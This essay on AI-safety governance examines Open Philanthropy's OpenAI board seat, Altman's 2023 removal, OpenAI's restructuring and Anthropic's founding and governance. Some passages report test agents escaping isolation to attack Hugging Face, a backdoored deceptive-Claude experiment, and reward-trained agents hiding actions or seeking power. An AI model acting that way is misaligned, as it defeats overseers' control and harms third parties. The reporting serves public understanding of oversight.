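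Open Philanthropy's judgement of OpenAI's leaders looks less sound in hindsight. It said they appeared to be "highly value-aligned" with it. It had disagreed with their early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, but by 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreements. Six years later, a director who had once worked for Open Philanthropy voted to dismiss the most important of those leaders.

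Open Philanthropy also disclosed its close ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff read the explanation of the grant before it went online. These ties probably gave Karnofsky a better view of OpenAI than most directors have of the organisations they oversee. They also meant that Open Philanthropy got some of its technical advice from employees of the organisation it was about to fund, and they eventually led to Karnofsky losing his board seat.

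Open Philanthropy planned to review the partnership thoroughly after three years and wrote down its questions in advance. One was whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". That is a demanding and sensible standard, but there is very little public evidence about whether the partnership met it.

The best evidence is a September 2017 note to Musk from Shivon Zilis, an associate of his who advised OpenAI. She wrote that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked" by the move towards a for-profit company and had potentially offered a more substantial sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, though he had not firmly committed. Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million. If this third-hand account is right, Karnofsky was using the prospect of money to influence the most important decision OpenAI faced. OpenAI did remain a pure nonprofit that autumn, but the founders'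 quarrel over control is enough to explain that, and the for-profit company followed in 2019.

### Was the seat worth the price?

Some defenders of the grant say that OpenAI did not need the money. One forum commenter, who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky about them, put the probability that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". In this view, OpenAI without the grant would have run short of cash sooner, and so would have raised its next round and created the for-profit company before 2019. The original backers might also have given more.

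Another participant objected that in this kind of research, more money buys more chances of a lucky success. Suppose, for illustration, that each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a model impressive enough to bring in large investors. Thirty million dollars would then pay for thirty attempts, with a 26 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰). If OpenAI could already afford a hundred attempts, the extra thirty would raise its chance from 63 to 73 per cent. The defender, citing experience on the board of Vicarious, another AI company, replied that investors there had needed an exciting story and some smaller milestones rather than one spectacular result.

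OpenAI's own accounts suggest that the money mattered more than its defenders acknowledge. If donors gave the nonprofit about $135 million in all, a $30 million grant was more than a fifth of the total. But the grant was still tiny compared with the billions the founders thought they needed, so it probably gave OpenAI more time and did not determine whether it survived.

According to the same discussion, OpenAI gave up little by granting the seat. Young companies routinely give board seats to major backers, and Altman would have loved Karnofsky to join but would not have minded a refusal. This makes the grant look less like a hard bargain and suggests that OpenAI's leaders did not expect one director to get in their way.

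Karnofsky later defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that, all else being equal, faster progress leaves less time to prepare. But he did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force, because he thought it had set important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than the company that would otherwise have taken its place. He also distinguished the grant from OpenAI's whole record, saying that much of the grant's purpose was to gain a say in early decisions, which he considered important. He did not name any decision in that answer that the grant had changed.

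Karnofsky gave up the seat in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had left OpenAI with others to start a competitor, Anthropic, which she helped lead. Helen Toner, a former senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year, and some people have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her.

A critic on the forum thought the real mistake was losing influence on the board. In the critic's view, a seat at what became the leading AGI company, with a nonprofit in control, might well have been worth $30 million, yet nobody seemed to have fought to keep it. Roughly half the board had ties to AI safety at the start of 2023, but no members did a year later. The criticism has some merit, although Karnofsky could hardly have stayed while married to a rival's co-founder. He described the arrangement as a seat "for a few years". A funder whose whole purpose was the partnership might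 have asked for the right to name a successor and for access to information that did not depend on the chief executive.

### The removal of Sam Altman

By the autumn of 2023 OpenAI's board had shrunk to six people. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company, and the other three were outsiders. Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur and a trustee of a British charity that supports effective altruist projects. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

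Toner later said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied. The directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said that on several occasions he gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes.

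Altman did consult the board about some releases. On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, he emailed the directors about releasing a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. Willison (2026) reproduces the email, in which Altman argued that the release would help discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funded. But the directors did not hear about ChatGPT, the product that set off the race, before its release, and they had no independent way of finding out what else they had missed.

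*Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) reports that Sutskever sent secret memos to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner in the autumn of 2023. He believed by then that OpenAI was close to AGI, and he told one director that he did not think Altman should have his "finger on the button". The New Yorker article also says he had assembled about seventy pages of internal messages as evidence. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*, he was so afraid of Altman that he sent them as disappearing messages. Toner said that two executives told the board in October that they could not trust Altman (Zeff, 2024, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'*).

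Altman was meanwhile trying to remove Toner from the board. In a paper she co-wrote, she had praised Anthropic for delaying its chatbot Claude to avoid adding to the hype. The Decoder relays allegations that Altman met directors one at a time to seek her removal and played their statements off against each other.

On 17 November 2023 Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed him from the board, saying publicly that he "was not consistently candid" with them. Days later, Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* found this explanation as confusing as it had been at first. Toner has since said that the decision was about trust, not AI safety. She added, in an interview summarised in The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*, that the directors wanted OpenAI to be better able to achieve its mission.

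Trust and safety are less distinct than they sound, because a part-time director learns about a company's safety work mostly from what its managers choose to report. Toner said in SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI* that the board was not getting the information it needed to make sure the company did the right thing. Still, the directors did not act to stop a particular model or experiment, so the episode does not show whether they could have.

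### Five days

Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". In a New Yorker passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman cites phone records as evidence that he spent over half of each day on calls. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and anyone who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, including Sutskever, who had helped start the crisis. Many of the signers had been expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, which the crisis put at risk.

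Toner says the staff heard that either Altman would return with a new board or OpenAI would be destroyed. She also told The Wall Street Journal that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an intimidation tactic, as Robison (2023) reports in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*. She answered that OpenAI's collapse would be consistent with the board's mission. This was a defensible reading of the directors' legal duty, which was to humanity rather than shareholders, but it was very unlikely to reassure employees. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were off the board.

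The directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his successor. By 2023 OpenAI consisted largely of skilled people, who could leave for another employer, and computing power, which belonged to Microsoft.

A competing explanation, which seems partly right, is that the board had enough power and used it badly. People who sympathised with the directors have complained that the board spent weeks in secret discussion without preparing a statement, asking the dissatisfied executives to speak on the record or working out what Altman would do once dismissed. If the directors had published some of Sutskever's evidence on the first day, a good part of the staff might have waited. But the nonprofit board existed so that it could act against the company's commercial interest, and whenever it did, employees with shares and investors with billions at stake would have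 fought it, however well it had prepared.

In 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the new board, rejected their account of events in the same magazine. Sworn testimony from Mira Murati, Altman's former chief technology officer, later gave the directors' complaint some support. According to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*, she said Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite. At the 2026 trial, Altman was asked about her testimony and said he had not seen it.

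In November 2026 Nilay Patel asked Toner on The Verge's podcast *Decoder* whether she would dismiss Altman again, and she said of course she would. The directors had known it would be painful. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) also reports her broader view that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She therefore wants different structures and more people involved.

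Hassabis drew nearly the opposite lesson from his failed negotiations with Google and decided to rely on personal trust. Toner's position is stronger, but OpenAI's unusual structure failed in 2023. She has since asked for compulsory disclosure and for independent auditors with access to the systems, both of which would operate from outside a company. In September 2026 she welcomed OpenAI's delay of its latest model. But she told NPR, in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), that the companies were locked in a race, and she questioned whether the public could trust them to weigh risks properly with a competitor close behind.

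### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI reorganised again in October 2025. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose. Investors' returns are no longer capped. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares, worth $130 billion at the time according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

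The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them, so control is not proportional to share ownership. It kept this power after months of tense negotiation with California's attorney general, who, like Delaware's, has legal authority over charities and could have opposed the restructuring.

The two attorneys general won 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a watchdog group that still regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public. When the company's directors decide a question of safety or security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and deploys its models. It can require precautions, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Foundation must notify California's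 attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

Nobody from the AI safety community was on the board when OpenAI made these commitments, so they cannot be credited to Karnofsky's or Toner's seat. The community can claim a more indirect contribution through OpenAI's charitable status, without which the attorneys general could not have intervened. Altman had proposed a nonprofit in the same email in which he argued that AI was unstoppable, and Karnofsky, if Zilis's note is accurate, tried to keep OpenAI one. OpenAI's employees also cannot defeat the attorneys general, as they did the 2023 board, by threatening to move to Microsoft.

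Musk sued in 2024 to enforce OpenAI's founding promises. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and an end to the new structure. The central question, according to Fortune (2026), was whether the founders' messages to Musk had created a charitable trust that Altman and Brockman later violated. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had missed the deadline for suing, and the judge accepted their advisory verdict. The verdict therefore left the central question undecided. Musk has said he will appeal. OpenAI had also shown the court evidence that he agreed in 2018 that it probably needed a for-profit arm. The deadline for claiming breach of charitable trust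 was three years, and it can take donors longer than that to see what a young organisation is turning into.

### What the committee can stop

The Safety and Security Committee has changed at least some decisions. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, testified at Musk's trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its questions and requests for data had held up releases on many other occasions. He said the company had not pushed back. His testimony is the clearest evidence that any safety body at OpenAI has altered what the company did. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models were involved, what the committee was worried about or how long the delays lasted. The length matters because a week's delay to check some results would be ordinary diligence, while two months during a race would be a real sacrifice.

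Much of the danger also falls outside the committee's power over releases. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The attack came out of tests on unreleased models, so a veto over releases would not have prevented it. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June and advised that the tests did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI patched before resuming tests on 7 July. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation.

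The committee may have had formal authority to intervene, because its approval right covers the company's actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI has not explained how it interprets that phrase. Someone would also have had to notice the problem before the committee could use that right, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have any staff of their own. The Foundation had hired people to give money away and run its operations, but it had no chief executive.

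Another problem with the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors is that, in the summer of 2026, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If they had to consider whether the company's directors had failed, nearly all of them would be judging themselves. Two directors who had recently joined both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent customers of OpenAI. In 2023 the nonprofit's board was willing to confront the chief executive but could not enforce its decision. The present board has firmer legal backing, but its members are less independent of the company.

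### Paul Christiano returns

The agreements gave OpenAI a year to name a second director who would sit only on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer. Christiano was living in Karnofsky's house and advising Open Philanthropy when it made its grant. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

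Christiano still advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. He will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government can make less use of one of its most experienced people.

He explained his decision in a post that was unusually alarming for a new director. He believed there was a meaningful risk that humanity would soon lose control of AI, catastrophically and irreversibly. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, and said the figures reflected his beliefs, not a precise model. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

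Christiano's argument begins with the automation of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that it might have the necessary capabilities within 18 months, and he thinks it could take from several months to several years. Once AI systems do all the research, each improvement makes the automated researchers better or more numerous, so they produce the next improvement sooner. If that loop is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, he thinks six months could bring more algorithmic progress than most of the past decade.

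He also worries that companies train AI agents by rewarding them for results, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they have done when doing so earns more reward. Recent incidents had persuaded him that this risk was more than theoretical. If companies build superintelligent systems without better alignment, he expects people to lose control of them permanently, and most people could then die.

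Christiano thought that an acceptable level of risk would require coordination within and between countries. He joined OpenAI's board because he thought developers could do a lot before then by strengthening their precautions, slowing down where necessary and publishing evidence about the risks. He wrote that OpenAI could significantly reduce the danger if it rose to the occasion. This is a more sober form of the insider strategy than in 2017, when Karnofsky joined leaders whose values he thought he shared. Christiano said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

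Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI, thought the appointment repeated the community's central error. He wrote that he was sad and disappointed, and that affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to behave in "low-integrity ways". He thinks the most important lesson of the past decade is how AGI companies captured so much of the AI safety movement. In his view, resisting capture starts with being willing to say plainly what those companies are doing, and he believed Christiano had in effect promised not to. Ngo also gave up his membership of Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley whose strategy he thinks owes more to Christiano than to anyone else.

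Others in the discussion were more sympathetic. One argued that some thoughtful people should give up their public voice to join powerful institutions, while others stay independent. A critic of OpenAI also found the role defensible, but on the assumption that Christiano would resign and say why if things went wrong. Ngo's objection applies directly to that assumption. Christiano has one vote on the Foundation's board and none on the company's, so much of his influence depends on what others think he would say if he left. He also signed a restrictive agreement when he left OpenAI in 2021 and had never mentioned it in public, which does not help him.

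However, Christiano published his estimates after his appointment, and few company directors tell the public that their industry might kill most people. He asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify. They cannot yet judge the committee's own work this way. Under the 2025 agreements, OpenAI must publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to disclose in the first one when and how the committee has delayed a model.

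## What did founding Anthropic achieve?

Anthropic's founders had already tried to steer OpenAI from senior positions inside it. Dario Amodei was its vice president for research and wrote most of the charter that commits OpenAI to developing powerful AI safely, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. He and some colleagues began leaving at the end of 2020 and set up Anthropic early in 2021. Safety-minded insiders were in charge there from the first day, whereas at DeepMind and OpenAI they had usually had to persuade somebody more powerful. Anthropic therefore shows what the insider strategy can do under the best conditions it has had.

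### Why they left

WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts that the founders did not believe OpenAI under Sam Altman was on a path to develop AI safely. Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a history of OpenAI, describes a more personal quarrel. She says Amodei and others complained to individual directors that Altman had let them think they had a say over the Microsoft investment and the release of GPT-3, when he had already decided both. Hao thinks the split was also about power, because Amodei wanted to direct AI development according to his own values.

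They were in a hurry. Some of them had found that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power, so the cost of competing would keep rising. One of those who left told Hao that anyone who wanted to start a rival was "on a clock".

Holden Karnofsky was still on OpenAI's board at the time, in the seat that came with Open Philanthropy's $30 million. The safety-minded executives decided that a new company was the better option even though they had a sympathetic director, who was also Amodei's brother-in-law. Their decision suggests that the board seat was of limited value.

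### Who paid

Anthropic's first funding came largely from people who shared its founders' fears about AI. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who had invested in DeepMind, led a $124 million round in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, took part. A year later Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then effective altruism's most famous donor, led a $580 million round, about $500 million of which came from FTX.

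Anthropic said its first funding round would pay for research into more reliable and general AI systems, and its second for large-scale experiments on the safety of big models. Tallinn, who had invested in the company, told Semafor in 2023 that Anthropic cared more about safety than other companies did, but that he was not sure it or anyone else should be handling something so dangerous.

The early investors got little control. Amodei has said that he saw enough warning signs in Bankman-Fried to give him non-voting shares and keep him off the board. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its bankruptcy managers sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy did sit on Anthropic's board until 2024, but by then Amazon and Google were providing most of the money. TIME put the total raised over the previous year at $7 billion, about ten times the first two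 rounds combined. As at DeepMind, the early backers mostly helped the company to exist sooner and trusted the founders to run it.

### The theory

The founders argued that safety research needs the most capable models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, reported from Anthropic's offices in 2023, called this the company's central paradox, because it has to build the technology it fears in order to study it. The founders also argued that a company at the frontier can show that safety and commercial success are compatible, drawing its rivals into what Amodei calls a "race to the top", and that governments are more likely to believe a warning from someone who has built the technology.

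NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes Amodei calling this a "middle way". He argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, and that building it too fast would be reckless.

Some evidence supports the claim about research. A Vox reporter watched Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, plan an experiment on a deliberately deceptive version of the company's Claude model. The model would have a public goal, such as being helpful, and a hidden one, such as using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to know whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers people rate highly, would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, warned him not to assume the answer, since naive deception might disappear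 in training. The results Hubinger and his colleagues published in January 2024 showed that standard safety training often left the hidden behaviour in place, and that it persisted most in the largest models.

An outsider could not easily have done that work in 2023, but it is less clear that the work required a company that sells a chatbot. Hubinger needed large models and permission to train them in unusual ways. A well-funded institute might have arranged both, though nobody had offered safety researchers that much computing power outside a business.

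Remmelt Ellen, who helps run the training programme AI Safety Camp, made the most sustained case against Anthropic in a 2025 forum essay. He argues that none of its safety research is groundbreaking enough to make up for the founders' part in speeding up AI. He is especially doubtful about interpretability, which he thinks has stalled at describing small pieces of a model under artificial conditions. In his view, publicising this research made AI safety look more tractable than it was while the same people kept building bigger models.

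Anthropic's dealings with lawmakers have been mixed. In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters. Anthropic opposed the first version, objecting that it let the state sue before any harm had occurred and arguing that the field was too young for anyone to know the best practices. It preferred to hold companies liable after harm occurred, which is an odd position for a company that warns of irreversible catastrophe. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in cautious support. The bill's backers considered the letter some of the most valuable help the bill received, but Newsom vetoed it.

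Ellen thinks that Anthropic weakened SB 1047 and then supported it too late. But in 2025 Amodei argued publicly against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Anthropic endorsed a narrower California transparency bill, which Newsom signed. The company has used its authority to get some regulation passed and to keep it light.

### The Claude that stayed in the laboratory

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It decided to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and began offering it to selected customers in early 2023. Anthropic explained that by then the gap between Claude and the models already available to the public had narrowed. Helen Toner praised this delay in the paper that annoyed Altman.

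Of all Anthropic's decisions, waiting to release a chatbot comes closest to passing the tests of real influence. No law required the company to wait, no customer or journalist was asking it to, and its leaders gave up the chance to release the first popular chatbot. ChatGPT made OpenAI a household name, and Anthropic spent years catching up in the consumer market.

Two facts make Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot in the summer of 2022 less significant. Hardly anyone knew then how much a chatbot would be worth, and ChatGPT's popularity surprised OpenAI's own staff, so Anthropic gave up much more than it could have expected to. The benefit was also small. Holding back may have delayed the rush to release chatbots by some months, but one company's restraint couldn't stop the others, and OpenAI started the rush when it released ChatGPT.

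### Was there a promise not to push the frontier?

Many people in the AI safety community supported Anthropic because they believed it would follow the leading companies and never overtake them. Anthropic's published position was vaguer. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), it said that it generally did not publish capabilities research, because it did not want to speed up capabilities progress, and that it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities. This left it free to build and sell the most capable model.

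Some people heard more than this in private. Moskovitz has recalled Amodei telling him that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Ellen got a similar impression from the early statements. No signed or published promise in those terms has appeared, so the dispute is about what the founders let their supporters believe.

Anthropic was telling investors from outside the community something different. Supporters learned from the news site TechCrunch, which obtained an investor presentation in April 2023, that the company planned to build a model ten times more capable than the best then available and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months.

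That year Anthropic offered a version of Claude that could read about 75,000 words at once, far more than ChatGPT could. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which many programmers came to prefer for work on large bodies of code. In October it became the first of the leading companies to release a model that could operate a computer by itself, although the early version worked badly. Ellen does not count any of these as a major advance on the state of the art, and he concedes that one could argue Anthropic had kept to its original commitments. He objects more to the direction of the work. He suggests that a safety researcher asked ten years earlier which projects to avoid might well have named software agents that write code and act on the internet.

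By 2026 Anthropic was clearly not a follower. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was doing some of the work. Amodei compares the company to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200, but he says it is choosing to go 90 and using the rest of its capacity to build its models properly.

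The company has also held back a model since then. In April 2026 it restricted Claude Mythos to selected partners, because internal tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to everyone, a model of the same class with extra safeguards that block some of its most dangerous capabilities, and kept the original Mythos restricted. Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales by waiting. But Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that the company waited when it felt it was ahead of its competitors. A company in the lead loses much less by delaying a release than one that has fallen behind.

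### Less reckless

Ellen agrees that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI about releasing models, but he thinks this is the wrong standard because Anthropic is still reckless. He believes the founders sped up AI twice, first through their work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and then by starting a competitor, and that nothing they did later could compensate. He also sees a pattern at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in which safety-minded donors and engineers back a founder they trust, the company comes to depend on big technology firms for computing power, and the disappointed supporters then back a new founder.

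Anthropic's defenders have to dispute Ellen's baseline, a world in which the founders refused to build the technology and campaigned against it instead. They compare Anthropic with a world in which the same race takes place and OpenAI, Google and Meta are the only serious competitors. By that comparison, Anthropic is an improvement because it withheld Claude in 2022 and restricted Mythos in 2026. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, worries about Anthropic's defence work but credits the company with investing in analysis of what its models can do and publishing at least some of the results.

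Both comparisons are reasonable, but they require different evidence. Anthropic's defenders can point to particular decisions to show that it behaves better than its rivals. To justify founding it, they must also show that the race would have been about as fast without it.

### A promise to pause

Anthropic's clearest commitment was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Existing models were at level 2. Anthropic had to strengthen its security and its protections against misuse before training or releasing anything at level 3, and it promised to define each new level before reaching the one below it. It also promised to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe.

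Paul Christiano, then a trustee of Anthropic, gave the best defence of such policies that autumn. He thought they made work on specific protections more urgent, gave outsiders something definite to criticise, and made a pause more likely if the protections weren't ready. But he did not think they could replace regulation, and wrote that an effectively enforced global pause would reduce the risk further.

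Others in the community disliked the whole idea. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the name implied that companies could scale responsibly and should keep going by default. Siméon Campos, who works on AI risk management, found that the policy left out basic steps that are standard in older industries, and thought it let companies promise more than they delivered.

The policy led Anthropic to add level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, including a filter meant to block help with biological weapons. But by then Anthropic had changed one of its promises. The 2023 text required it to define level 4 publicly, which it had not done. A spokesperson called that text "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

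Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic explained that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. Kaplan said in an interview that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training. The company had also hoped in 2023 that its example would lead to binding rules for everyone, but governments had largely not provided them.

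These reasons are serious, and a lone pause might well achieve little. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and it made the promise without requiring them to match it. The promise was valuable because it didn't depend on what anyone else did. Once it depends on a comfortable lead, it applies mainly when stopping would sacrifice little. The original promise lasted two years and five months, and Anthropic never publicly invoked it. Under the insider strategy, rules written by early arrivals are supposed to last, but the people who wrote this one were still running the company when they removed it.

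On the morning of the company's stock market listing, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe. He added that the company would not give in to business or political pressure. His promise is stronger than the written policy because it has no exception for a close race.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the week that Anthropic gave up the pause pledge, it refused to drop terms that ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It had been supplying American defence and intelligence agencies since November 2024 through Palantir, a company whose software the armed forces use for intelligence and targeting. In 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

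The Pentagon wanted the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. Negotiations broke down in February 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain, a label meant for suppliers that a hostile power might control. Anthropic sued.

This decision does well on the tests. Anthropic could have kept the contract by deleting two restrictions, as Google showed when it accepted a contract for any lawful use the same year. The $200 million was small relative to Anthropic's revenue, but the supply-chain label also threatened its business with every customer that works for the Pentagon. The government was pressing Anthropic to drop the restrictions, so outside pressure can't explain the refusal, although wanting to keep its staff and reputation may have contributed.

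The episode also counts against part of Ellen's argument. He wrote in 2025 that Anthropic campaigned on dangers it could address with little sacrifice, such as speculative risks from future models, and kept quiet about domestic government surveillance and autonomous warfare because speaking up would cost it business. A few months later, Anthropic made a large sacrifice over those two issues.

His other complaint still holds. Anthropic had supplied the military for more than a year before the dispute, on classified networks where it could see little of what its customers did. Kreps asks how a partnership with Palantir, which works on targeting, serves humanity. The dispute was also about what people may do with an obedient AI, so it provides little evidence about how Anthropic would behave if the danger came from the model itself and caution meant falling behind OpenAI.

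### Who controls the company now

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. The company raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history and another $26 billion privately. At the end of the first day's trading, its market value was $1.75 trillion.

The founders had prepared for outside shareholders. Anthropic divides power between its founders and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. After financial pressure defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, worried investors and clients asked the company's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he said it couldn't.

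The founders hold their power through a company called Founder LLC, which owns a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Ordinary shareholders have the other 49.9 per cent. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that selling more shares doesn't dilute the founders' majority. Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent) each own roughly a tenth of Anthropic, but their shares carry no votes on general matters, according to *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (Financial Express, 2026).

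Founder LLC has seven members, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, and each has one vote. If most of them can't agree, the special share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders, so a split among the founders would give stock market investors more influence. Ben Mann, another former OpenAI researcher, is not a member, but Anthropic told Dina (2026) that it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

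The trust also has one special share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. It is meant to have five trustees, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its influence has grown slowly. In late 2023 it chose one of five directors, and an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*) that even with a majority it could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. The prospectus also gives it no authority over daily management or strategy, so it can only choose directors who might act.

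Sources disagree about how many of the board's seven directors the trust really chooses. NPR and *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) both give the trust four seats and the founders three. According to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the trust directly elects three directors, and shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders expect to control. The seventh seat may legally count as the trust's because the trust makes the nomination, but the trust does not control a director whom the founders can block or protect from removal.

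The trustees' choices so far have not reassured critics. They appointed to the board Jay Kreps, who built a software company, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. Anthropic praised both for their experience growing businesses. Ellen complains that neither knows anything about safety, and that the trust had fewer than five members for almost two years. In April 2026 the trust added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Unlike them, he comes from an industry that must prove its products safe before selling them, which Ellen holds up as a model for AI.

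The founders' stated reason for keeping control is that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the filing described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, calls the trust a gamble on the character of five people, whom the founders helped select at the start.

### How to get rid of the trust

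The trust's designers also wanted a check on the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that a supermajority of stockholders could overrule the trust, and that the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. It calls the arrangement "a kind of modest experiment".

Critics thought stockholders might still be able to overrule the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could act against stockholders' wishes. The concern persisted in June 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the trust.

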